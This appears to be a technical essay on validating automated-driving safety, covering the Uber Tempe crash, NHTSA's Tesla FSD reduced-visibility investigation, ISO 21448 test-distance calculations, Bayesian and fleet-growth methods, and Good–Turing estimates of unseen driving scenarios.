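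People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of the road. The company trained its operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving. Its cars had covered this route about 50,000 times. One of the NTSB's findings accordingly refers to Uber's failure to manage an *anticipated* risk from the system's limitations.

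Uber had probably not anticipated the combination of a person with a bicycle, at night, whose label kept changing while the software discarded her tracking history. The people who trained the operators knew about jaywalking, but the software's list of goals did not include it, and apparently nobody knew how the system would fail. Counting Tempe as a rare surprise would understate the risk, because jaywalking was common and the car depended on either classifying each jaywalker consistently or having an attentive operator.

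### Tesla's degraded cameras

In the Tesla case, the question is whether the company's system for detecting poor visibility works. Nobody disputes that the developers foresaw the condition. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and it introduced a "degradation detection system" to identify when the cameras' view was impaired.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can press a manufacturer to recall its cars, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 17 October 2024. Despite its name, FSD, now sold as "Supervised", is a Level 2 system, which means the driver must watch the road at all times, so it isn't an ADS as ISO 34501 uses the term. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the document that opened the evaluation, lists four crashes in conditions such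 as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, the Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more technical stage. By then the case covered nine crashes, still with one death, and the agency was examining six more incidents that might be related. The estimated number of vehicles had risen to 3,203,754 because the case now included 2025 and 2026 models. That is the number of cars equipped with FSD, not the number known to be defective.

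NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes of the same kind. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

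NHTSA's wording does not distinguish crashes in which the system never detected the poor visibility from those in which it detected it too late. A detector that misses glare needs better inputs or training, whereas one that detects glare a second before impact may need a lower threshold. The finding also covers only a small set of crashes. The agency says only that the data "raise concerns" about the system, both as originally deployed and as later updated, and has not yet concluded that there is a defect.

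One plausible explanation is that the self-check depended on the same impaired images, though this is an inference and not a finding. If glare hides the car ahead, the remaining picture can resemble an empty road, and the software may not detect that anything is missing. Radar could have supplied independent evidence. Investigators consider "Radar Saves Us", one of the papers Tesla gave the agency, particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and the title alone does not show whether they support this explanation.

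### Tesla's update and the missing data

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The other six would presumably have happened anyway. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

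Tesla has also described a more ambitious remedy. According to NHTSA, the company has said publicly, including on an April 2025 earnings call, that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates camera degradation in glare. The agency has since asked for the test results and a list of the cars that can use the technique. Even if the claim about glare is right, it would not mean that the cameras can see through fog or dust.

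Tesla's detailed account is not public. In *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its initial response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles.

The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. If engineers search for visibility crashes by looking for visibility alerts, they will also miss those in which the detector failed to notice the degradation and the car raised no alert. An overconfident perception system lowers the estimate of the remaining risk in the same way.

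Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars also don't give a crash rate. In July 2026, the agency asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would provide a denominator. But estimating the risk in fog requires the distance driven in fog with FSD switched on, which a detector that fails to recognise fog can't measure.

### The driver as the last safeguard

The supervisor in Tempe was a trained employee whose job was to watch the road, whereas Tesla relies on its customers to supervise. In a 2025 email, Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defect investigations, reminded Tesla that it instructs drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. Topka asked how the company reconciled those instructions with its public statements, and worried that a proposed feature would encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much.

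Drivers who can see fog or low sun through the windscreen still cannot see whether it has impaired the software. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA does not claim in the request that this change caused any of the crashes, but a silent yellow message is presumably easier to miss.

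The same request lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. One says that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, says it "can operate in all conditions". In a third, which bears directly on unknown scenarios, Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". Koopman's example of two hypothetical cars shows why even that many miles do not guarantee a safe reaction to every rare scenario.

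### What a measurement would require

ISO 21448 calls for explicit evaluation of scenario types that developers have already identified. For Uber, this would have meant testing how the software predicted the paths of jaywalkers, with and without bicycles. For Tesla, it means measuring how often and how soon the degradation detector recognises glare, fog and dust. A known condition can still contain unknown unsafe scenarios. For example, a detector may recognise most fog but fail when low sun shines through it.

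NHTSA's July request covers much of the data such a measurement needs. The agency asks for the number of training and test examples with fog, glare and dust, and for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detector. It also asks for the time between an obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it, and for the confidence value that triggers each alert. Finally, it asks about any changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased the number of misses. Uber faced the same trade-off between false braking and misses when it added its one-second delay.

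These figures would give the detector's miss rate but would not be enough to establish its calibration. The miss rate would also apply only to the conditions in Tesla's test set. In one of its 24 questions, the agency asks Tesla to describe the reduced-visibility conditions that its system cannot recognise, but Tesla can describe only those it has discovered.

Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the latest public filing, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on alert thresholds, false braking and the "Radar Saves Us" paper. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reports that such an analysis typically takes up to 18 months, which would mean September 2027, and usually ends with the agency closing the case or pushing for a recall.

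## How far to drive without a failure: the emergency-braking example in ISO 21448

NHTSA can't calculate a crash rate from its nine Tesla crashes because it doesn't have the mileage. ISO 21448 suggests that, before release, manufacturers decide how often a hazardous event may happen, calculate how far the car must drive without one, and then drive that distance. The standard's worked example is an emergency braking system that brakes when it shouldn't. If one such event per million kilometres is acceptable, driving about 3 million km without any supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the system meets that limit. For road deaths the same formula gives hundreds of millions of miles, which is why much of the research is on defensible ways to drive less.

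### An acceptable rate of unintended braking

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system sometimes brakes for a threat that does not exist. The driver behind may then hit the braking car, or the car's occupants may fall. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains how ISO 21448 derives a test from this hazard.

Engineers first choose a benchmark. In the standard's example, the system's unnecessary braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Since AEB exists to prevent those collisions, it shouldn't create more of them than it could prevent. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles in a country drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If drivers cover 500 billion km and have 500,000 such collisions, the benchmark is one unnecessary braking event per million km.

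The standard recommends using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the target stricter. Engineers can also add a safety factor; a factor of two halves the acceptable rate and doubles the required test distance. The benchmark is already strict in that most unnecessary braking does not end in a collision. However, real AEB systems can't prevent every rear-end collision, so they prevent less harm than the comparison assumes, which makes the benchmark more lenient.

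### The failure-free distance

The calculation assumes that unintended braking follows a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is $r$ per kilometre, one expects $r\tau$ events over a distance $\tau$, and the probability of none at all is $e^{-r\tau}$. Now take a system that brakes unnecessarily at exactly the acceptable rate $A$. The engineers want such a system to have at most a small probability $\alpha$ of getting through the test by luck, and a worse system will have an even smaller one. So they require

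$$e^{-A\tau} \le \alpha, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \tau \ge \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A} .$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $-\ln \alpha$ is 3.00. If the acceptable rate is one event per million km, the car must drive 3.0 million km without unintended braking. Engineers can also decide before the test to tolerate a few events, but the test must then be longer. The table gives the distance in millions of kilometres for the same acceptable rate.

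| Confidence level | No events | One event allowed | Two events allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8.4 |

ISO 21448 uses a 67% confidence level in its example but does not prescribe a level. Reichenbächer and colleagues quote the standard as requiring "sufficient confidence" for unknown hazardous scenarios. Raising the level from 67% to 99% makes the test about four times as long.

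The 95% confidence level means that an unacceptable system has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% probability of being acceptable. The test also rejects many acceptable systems. A system that brakes unnecessarily half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that does so a tenth as often has a 74% chance. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system must brake unnecessarily about 58 times less often than the limit allows.

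### Counting only the harmful events

The basic test treats every unnecessary braking event as if it caused harm. The standard allows engineers to correct this by estimating how often such an event exposes someone to danger, how often nobody can then control the situation, and how often the outcome in those cases is severe enough to count. Suppose another car is following closely in half of all cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 40% of those, and half of these collisions cause harm. Then one unnecessary braking event in ten is harmful (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1).

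If one harmful event per million km is acceptable and one in ten braking events causes harm, then ten braking events per million km are acceptable, and the required distance falls from 3 million km to 0.3 million km. The shorter distance is enough only if the one-in-ten share is right. If the true share is one in five, a system at the new limit causes twice the acceptable harm. The three estimates have no confidence levels of their own, and they may depend on the system. For example, a system that brakes for motorway signs will have more fast traffic behind it than a system that brakes in car parks.

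### Why the test covers scenarios nobody has listed

Engineers can run a distance test without knowing which scenarios, such as particular bridges, signs or shadows, could make the system brake, because representative driving includes them all in their natural proportions. The test puts an upper bound on how often they cause braking overall.

Koopman's second hypothetical car, with its 100,000 very rare surprises, shows the benefit. Together the surprises occur once every million miles on average, so the car would have a 95% chance of failing a test that requires 3 million miles without a failure. The engineers would then learn that the car was too dangerous, even though they had identified almost none of the surprises.

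This calculation depends on the test driving resembling real use. Suppose a system brakes unnecessarily only in fog, 20 times per million km of fog, and customers do 10% of their driving in fog. They experience two events per million km, twice the limit. If the test fleet also drives 10% of its distance in fog, the expected number of events in 3 million km is six, and the system will almost certainly fail. If the fleet drives only 1% of its distance in fog, the expected number is 0.6, and the system has a 55% chance of passing. As Reichenbächer and colleagues note, the standard requires the validation activities as a whole to cover the possible scenarios representatively.

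Somebody also has to notice each event. Unintended braking is easy to notice because the people in the car feel it. A pedestrian whom the car failed to detect and narrowly avoided hitting may leave no trace in the log, particularly if the detector was overconfident. If the log contains only half the events, 3 million km without a recorded event supports a limit of two events per million km instead of one. Undetected pedestrians would also need their own validation target, since the standard's calculation deals with one kind of hazardous behaviour at a time.

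### One failure, or one software update

A system that brakes unnecessarily 2.9 million km into a 3.0 million km test has failed. If the event was potentially serious, the engineers have to modify the system and start again from zero. They can't extend the test instead, even if they are convinced the event was bad luck. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test. If the team responds to one event by extending the test to 4.7 million km, the distance for one permitted event, that chance rises to 7.6%. If the team keeps repeating the original test on the same system, the chance of at least one pass exceeds 50% by the 14th attempt.

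A software update also resets the count, because the new version may have a different failure rate. Twenty test cars driving 500 km a day would take 300 days to cover 3 million km, so a team that changed its software every three months would never finish. Companies therefore commonly replay recorded sensor data through the new version. This is a reasonable substitute when testing for unintended braking, since the test only needs to show whether the system would have braked. But the sensors have to stay the same, because even moving one can affect what the software detects.

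### Road deaths and the 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applies the same reasoning to fully autonomous cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.00 by that rate gives 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the shortest distance calculated, and it assumes that nobody dies during the test. The others allow for failures. All are calculated at 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

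| Claim about the car | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at most that of human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries before release. The distances required now look more attainable. EVwire (2026), a trade newsletter, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo had covered more than 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026 and was adding over 4 million a week. At that pace it would have passed 275 million miles that summer.

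This doesn't mean that Waymo has passed the test, because the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths and come from one unchanged system. At 4 million miles a week, a single software version would need 69 weeks to drive that far. The mix of places where Waymo drives also changes, and Waymo wrote in its June 2026 safety update that its operating environment had "changed substantially" since the previous analysis. The 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years at the same weekly rate.

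Evidence about more frequent events accumulates much sooner. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, and says its results there are statistically significant. That fits with Kalra and Paddock's figure of 3.9 million miles for injuries. However, a low injury rate does not by itself establish a low death rate.

### Ten ways to drive less

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt and Continental, a car-parts supplier that funded the work and would benefit from shorter tests. The paper still gives a rather discouraging assessment of ten ways to shorten them, though it describes its ratings as subjective.

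| Approach | How it would save distance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Count only harmful events | Raises the acceptable rate of the behaviour | Wrong if the factors depend on one another |
| Measure an earlier, more frequent event | Frequent events give precise estimates sooner | The link to the hazardous event may change with the system |
| Use redundancy | Each independent channel gets an easier target | Channels may share weaknesses |
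| Accept less certainty | Lowers the confidence level or safety factor | Weakens the evidence itself |
| Test sequentially | Allows a decision at any point in the drive | Seldom shortens a test without failures |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Adds earlier knowledge | No agreed way to express that knowledge |
| Choose demanding routes | Produces failures sooner | No established correction for the unusual mix of roads |
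| Extrapolate from near misses | Uses events that fall short of the hazard | Depends on how one measures nearness |
| Adapt old recordings to new sensors | Replaces new driving | No published method for validating the result |
| Test selected scenarios | Replaces driving with simulations or track tests | No agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

One of these methods measures an earlier event. An AEB system predicts collisions before it decides to brake, and it makes many false predictions that it never acts on. If at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking, a limit of one braking event per million km becomes a limit of 100 false predictions per million km, which a short drive can check. However, the engineers must first show that the one-in-100 ratio holds. With half of the 5% error allowance assigned to this step, they need 368 false predictions without any braking. At 100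 per million km, collecting them takes 3.7 million km, which is longer than the original test. The method therefore saves distance only if these predictions come from another source, such as recordings made for an older model, and the engineers must then show that the old recordings are equivalent to new ones.

Redundant sensors pose a similar problem because their mistakes may not be independent. If two sensors each miss one object in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same object only once in a million. But Cao and colleagues' camera and LiDAR detectors jointly missed six times as many objects as independence would imply.

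Sequential testing, in which engineers keep a running comparison between two hypotheses about the failure rate, helps more when failures occur, because the test can continue, than when the vehicle drives without a failure. To finish a failure-free drive sooner than the basic test at 99% confidence, the engineers would have to accept at least about a 92% chance of rejecting a system as good as the one they hoped to approve.

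Extrapolating from near misses is better supported by results. Researchers who applied it to ordinary driving obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics from much less driving than the basic test requires, but the rates varied with the measure of criticality they chose. The paper considers this approach and measuring earlier events especially worth pursuing, partly because both reveal something about how the system behaves. It found no alternative that could fully replace road testing.

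It is therefore unclear what manufacturers should do for more automated cars. The paper quotes a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. That is hard to reconcile with the usual derivation, which gives distances too long to be feasible at higher levels of automation.

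### Starting from partial knowledge

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's mileage and its failures. In a December 2025 post to the System Safety mailing list's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread, a researcher who had reworked their problem called this unrealistic, because developers take many precautions that give them some confidence in a car before it goes into service. Bayesian inference is the obvious way to include this confidence. Engineers assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, then update those probabilities as the car drives.

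But nobody can really justify a complete set of probabilities, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on which set is chosen. In the braking example, one standard choice for people with no prior knowledge gives the familiar 3.0 million km, and another gives 1.9 million km.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires much less prior information. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), engineers state only the probability, $\theta$, that the car already meets an ambitious safety goal, and a limit on how safe any car could be. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those statements gives the least confidence in the claim.

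When there are no failures, that worst case is simple. It places the probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal, a rate $\varepsilon$, and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$, the highest acceptable rate. A far more dangerous car would soon reveal itself by causing a death, whereas one that is barely unacceptable is the hardest to distinguish from a good one. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the car is acceptable is at least

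$$c = \frac{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-pn}} .$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ to 1% of that rate. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence. The first and third figures are theirs, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
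|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The figure falls to 69 million because the engineer starts with 90% confidence and needs the driving only to raise it to 95%. An engineer who starts at 95% needs no driving at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from simulation, the verification of simple safety subsystems and the record of similar products. This evidence may well be good, but it has to support a claim that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

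CBI protects engineers against unjustified details in the prior distribution, but not against a $\theta$ that is too high. A team that underestimates the danger from unknown scenarios will probably also overestimate $\theta$. If the evidence justified a $\theta$ of only 50%, the team could justify 68% confidence after the 69 million miles, though it would believe it had 95%.

With $\theta$ at 90%, one death raises the mileage CBI requires from 69 million to about 1.6 billion under the general version of the formula. This version depends on the engineers' lower limit on the death rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per $10^{15}$ miles. Once a death has occurred, the worst case is that a good car would be almost perfect. A death would be extraordinarily unlikely in such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car is bad. In a longer comparison with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues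 found that CBI needed 79 billion miles, while Kalra and Paddock's method needed 5 billion.

Zhao and colleagues also extended the method to a new software version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, those miles count in full and they need no more. If they are 99% sure, the new version needs 19 million miles of its own. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed, because the 90% prior confidence applied to the old version and the engineers have only their 80% confidence that the new one is no worse.

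### Growing the fleet in stages

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) address the more modest question of how likely a fleet is to get through its next period of operation without a mishap, and use the answer to decide how fast the fleet may grow.

Their starting point is $P$, the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If the fleet has already driven a distance $T$ without a mishap, the probability that it will drive a further $kT$ without one is at least

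$$\min_q \frac{P + (1-P)\,e^{-q(1+k)T}}{P + (1-P)\,e^{-qT}} ,$$

where $q$ is the mishap rate the system would have if it did contain a fault. Taking the minimum over $q$ again means assuming the worst case, a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far and frequent enough to cause trouble soon. Bishop and colleagues call the distance $kT$ the confidence horizon. The table gives the value of $P$ needed for each horizon.

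| Horizon as a multiple of past driving | For a 90% chance of no mishap | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |

In one example, the decision-makers are 80% confident in a new car and want at least a 90% chance of no mishap. That gives a horizon of further driving equal to three times the driving done so far. One car runs for a month without trouble, which justifies running three cars the next month and then nine the month after. By then the fleet has driven 13 car-months and has a horizon of another 39, enough for the nine cars to continue for 4.3 months. At 10,000 km per car per month, those 13 car-months amount to only 130,000 km. Such a short record can support a decision because the claim is limited to a chance of at most about 10% that something goes wrong in the next few months.

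A fleet that expands too quickly uses up its horizon. Five driverless trucks that have worked in a mine for two years have accumulated 120 vehicle-months. With $P$ at 92%, this record supports another 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five trucks. If the operator adds ten trucks every month, the 600 vehicle-months run out after about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months.

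The method suits the mine better than a city. A simple safety function in a controlled environment might plausibly have no dangerous faults, but Bishop and colleagues expect little confidence that a robotaxi has none, and they recommend the method only for its early operation. They suggest replacing the assumption of no faults with one of a very low mishap rate, as in the test-car example. This approximation works over short distances.

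A single mishap removes all the confidence the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable for early testing, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 km would be alarming in a car meant to have fewer than one in 100 million km. The method also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Safe driving in summer can't justify a winter service, and one test car can't sample every region where the fleet will later operate. Uber's decision in 2017 to put one operator in each car instead of two was such a change, because its earlier safe driving had been recorded with two people supervising the car.

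### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

The calculations so far have assumed that engineers have a correct and sufficiently detailed record of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when the log records that a safety monitor made a mistake but not which kind. The monitor either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes, so it can err by intervening unnecessarily, as in the braking example, or by failing to intervene when it should.

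The CBI analysis counts the monitor's decisions instead of miles. Ignoring the kind of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but can make an enormous difference after one. In one comparison, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, and the engineers want to regain the 95% confidence they had before. They need roughly 10 billion further decisions without a failure if they ignore the kind of failure, and about 10 trillion if they take it into account. The reliability target is illustrative and extremely strict, so the ratio of about 1,000 is more informative than the numbers themselves.

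If the engineers have weaker prior knowledge, no amount of further evidence is enough. Suppose they know that no monitor is perfect but can't rule out that a good one makes only one kind of mistake. In the worst case, a good monitor sometimes fails to intervene but never intervenes unnecessarily. A single unnecessary intervention would then prove that the monitor that made it isn't a good one. The engineers can avoid this problem if they have evidence that even the best monitors make both kinds of mistake at some minimum rate.

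A less detailed log can therefore make a system look better, even with a method designed to be pessimistic. Salako and Muhammad recommend that engineers who don't know which kinds of failure occurred repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest confidence. With two failures of unknown kind, for example, they would run it for two unnecessary interventions, two missed ones, and one of each.

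They also examined the case where successive decisions may not be independent. Confidence at first rises with each failure-free decision, as usual, but eventually starts to fall, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions have stayed easy. A car that spends months on the same quiet roads could produce such a run even if its monitor were unacceptable.

Deciding whether an intervention was a mistake can be difficult too. Once the monitor has made the car brake, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and a safe outcome doesn't show that the braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened from the data recorded beforehand, often with a simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that these reconstructions are correct.

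## Estimating the share of driving scenarios not yet seen

A failure-free test drive helps engineers bound how often a car fails, but it doesn't show how many kinds of situation they have yet to encounter. If many types of scenario appear exactly once in the fleet's log, there are probably others, about as common, that have not appeared at all. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next scene will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of scenes. This estimate depends heavily on how finely engineers sort scenes into types, and it is too coarse for very rare hazards.

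### Why types seen once predict new ones

Alan Turing devised the estimate while working on the Enigma code in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good later forgot the details. Statisticians have since applied the same idea to unobserved animal species and, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes, to words Shakespeare never used in his known writings.

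If we shuffle a log of $n$ scenes and set the last one aside, its type is missing from the other $n-1$ scenes exactly when that type appears once in the whole log. Every scene is equally likely to be last, so the probability of this is $\Phi_1/n$, where $\Phi_1$ is the number of types that appear once.

The algebra gives the same result. If a type has probability $p$, the chance that it is absent from the first $n-1$ scenes and then turns up is $p(1-p)^{n-1}$. The chance that it appears exactly once somewhere among $n$ scenes is $n$ times as large, because there are $n$ places where it could appear. Adding up over all types $x$,

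$$P(\text{scene } n \text{ is of a new type}) = \sum_x p_x (1-p_x)^{n-1} = \frac{E[\Phi_1]}{n} ,$$

where $E[\Phi_1]$ is the average number of types seen once. Nothing in this depends on how many types exist. In the version that *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) presents, the number may even be infinite.

The estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most $1/n$, because engineers want to know about scene $n+1$, and by then the log contains one more scene than the estimate is based on. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), which applies the idea to software testing, points out that overestimating is the better error for a release decision. The estimate from any single log can still be too low.

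### A fleet log with 600 types seen once

Suppose a fleet has logged 200,000 scenes, and 600 scenario types appear exactly once. The estimated share of driving scenes that belong to types not yet seen is 600/200,000, or 0.3%. The engineers then divide each type by weather, so that "cyclist passing a parked van" becomes separate types for dry roads, rain, fog and snow. The same scenes now include 4,000 types that appear only once, which raises the estimate to 2%. The last row of the table assumes that 1% of scenes of a new type are unsafe for the car.

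| | Original types | Types divided by weather |
|---|---|---|
| Types seen once | 600 | 4,000 |
| Chance that the next scene is of a new type | 0.3% (1 in 333) | 2% (1 in 50) |
| Chance that it is also unsafe | 0.003% (1 in 33,000) | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |

Both figures in the middle row can be right because they measure different things. The last row is less certain, since there is no reason to expect the unsafe share to be 1% in both columns. Every scene that is new under the original types is also new under the finer ones, which add familiar situations in unfamiliar weather. If these added scenes were all harmless, the unsafe share would fall to 0.15% and the rate would stay at 1 in 33,000. If some of them are dangerous, the true rate is higher, and those dangers were hidden in the original list inside types that the engineers considered covered.

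Engineers may be able to estimate the unsafe share instead of assuming it. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) proves that the probability of unseen types with a particular property can be estimated with the same kind of error bound as the probability of all unseen types. The engineers could reconstruct the 600 scenes in simulation and count those in which the car behaves hazardously. If there were six, the estimate would be 6/200,000, or 0.003%. The property has to stay fixed, so the result applies to only one version of the software. The estimate is also imprecise, because a similar log could easily have contained three or ten such scenes.

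### How far off the estimate can be

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, calculated that the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, is between 0.608/$n$ and 0.618/$n$ in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of scenes. For 200,000 scenes, the square root of this error is about 0.17 percentage points, more than half of the 0.3% estimate. A hazard that occurs in one scene in a million has a probability of 0.0001%, about 1,700 times smaller than 0.17 percentage points.

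That worst case looks very different from the invented log, however. It has about 235,000 equally likely types, and 43% of new scenes would be of an unseen type. Rajaraman and colleagues also give a formula that depends on the numbers of types seen once and twice, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$:

$$\text{mean squared error} \approx \frac{\Phi_1 + 2\Phi_2 - \Phi_1^2/n}{n^2}$$

If 200 types appear twice in the log, the typical error is about 0.016 percentage points, so 0.3% is a fairly good estimate of how often new types occur.

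A sample of 200,000 scenes is too small to estimate the rate of rare hazards. The smallest estimate above zero is five per million, which results when exactly one hazardous type is seen once. If none of the types seen once is hazardous, the estimate is zero, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a billion. To estimate a rate of one in a million, engineers need millions of scenes, much as they need millions of kilometres for a failure-free test.

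A better formula would not help much. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a genetic algorithm to find estimators with roughly 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, which makes the typical error about 11% smaller. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a worst-case mean squared error below about 0.25/$n$, or 0.11 percentage points here.

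### Collecting every type

Test engineers often ask a different question, namely when they can stop collecting scenarios. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat it as a coupon collector's problem. A collector buys random picture cards until the set is complete, and the mathematics gives the number of cards needed. Here the cards are scenario types such as "lane change" or "cut-in". The method has four steps:

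1. Count how often each known type occurs in the recorded driving.
2. Add one hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen probability, $p_{\text{new}}$, and scale down the others so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws by which 95% of the simulated collections are complete.

If the real log is longer than that and contains no further type, the engineers may stop.

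Three of the four type lists in the experiments were fictional, and one used published frequencies from US driving data. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) tried the method on real data from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes, each with up to nine vehicles, into 64, 128 or 256 categories, though it left three of the 256 empty. The table shows how many scenes each list requires at 95%.

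| List of types | Number of types | $p_{\text{new}}$ = 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, fictional | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Highway, fictional | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, from US data | 6 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, fictional | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Highway, recorded | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Highway, recorded | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
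| Highway, recorded | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of these figures are close to $3/p_{\text{new}}$, the same rule as for a failure-free drive. The simulation adds information beyond this rule only when known types are rarer than the hypothetical one, as in the fictional city with 30 types.

Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of types hardly matters, whereas Roßberg and colleagues found that more categories require more data. These findings are compatible because the rarest types determine the result in both studies, and dividing scenes more finely creates rare types. The requirement of 29,986 scenes for 128 categories is about what one would expect if one category contained only one of the 9,841 training scenes. Under the coupon model, the 600 types seen once in the invented fleet log would raise the requirement to about 1.9 million scenes, so the engineers would need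 to keep collecting data.

In the highway study, the team balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, which they are not on a real road, so the category frequencies are not an operational profile. The team also stopped at 100,000 simulation runs because its formula required trillions. That requirement seems to come from allowing an error of only 0.01 scenes, whereas Hauer and colleagues allowed 1% of the average. By their standard, 100,000 runs would be ample.

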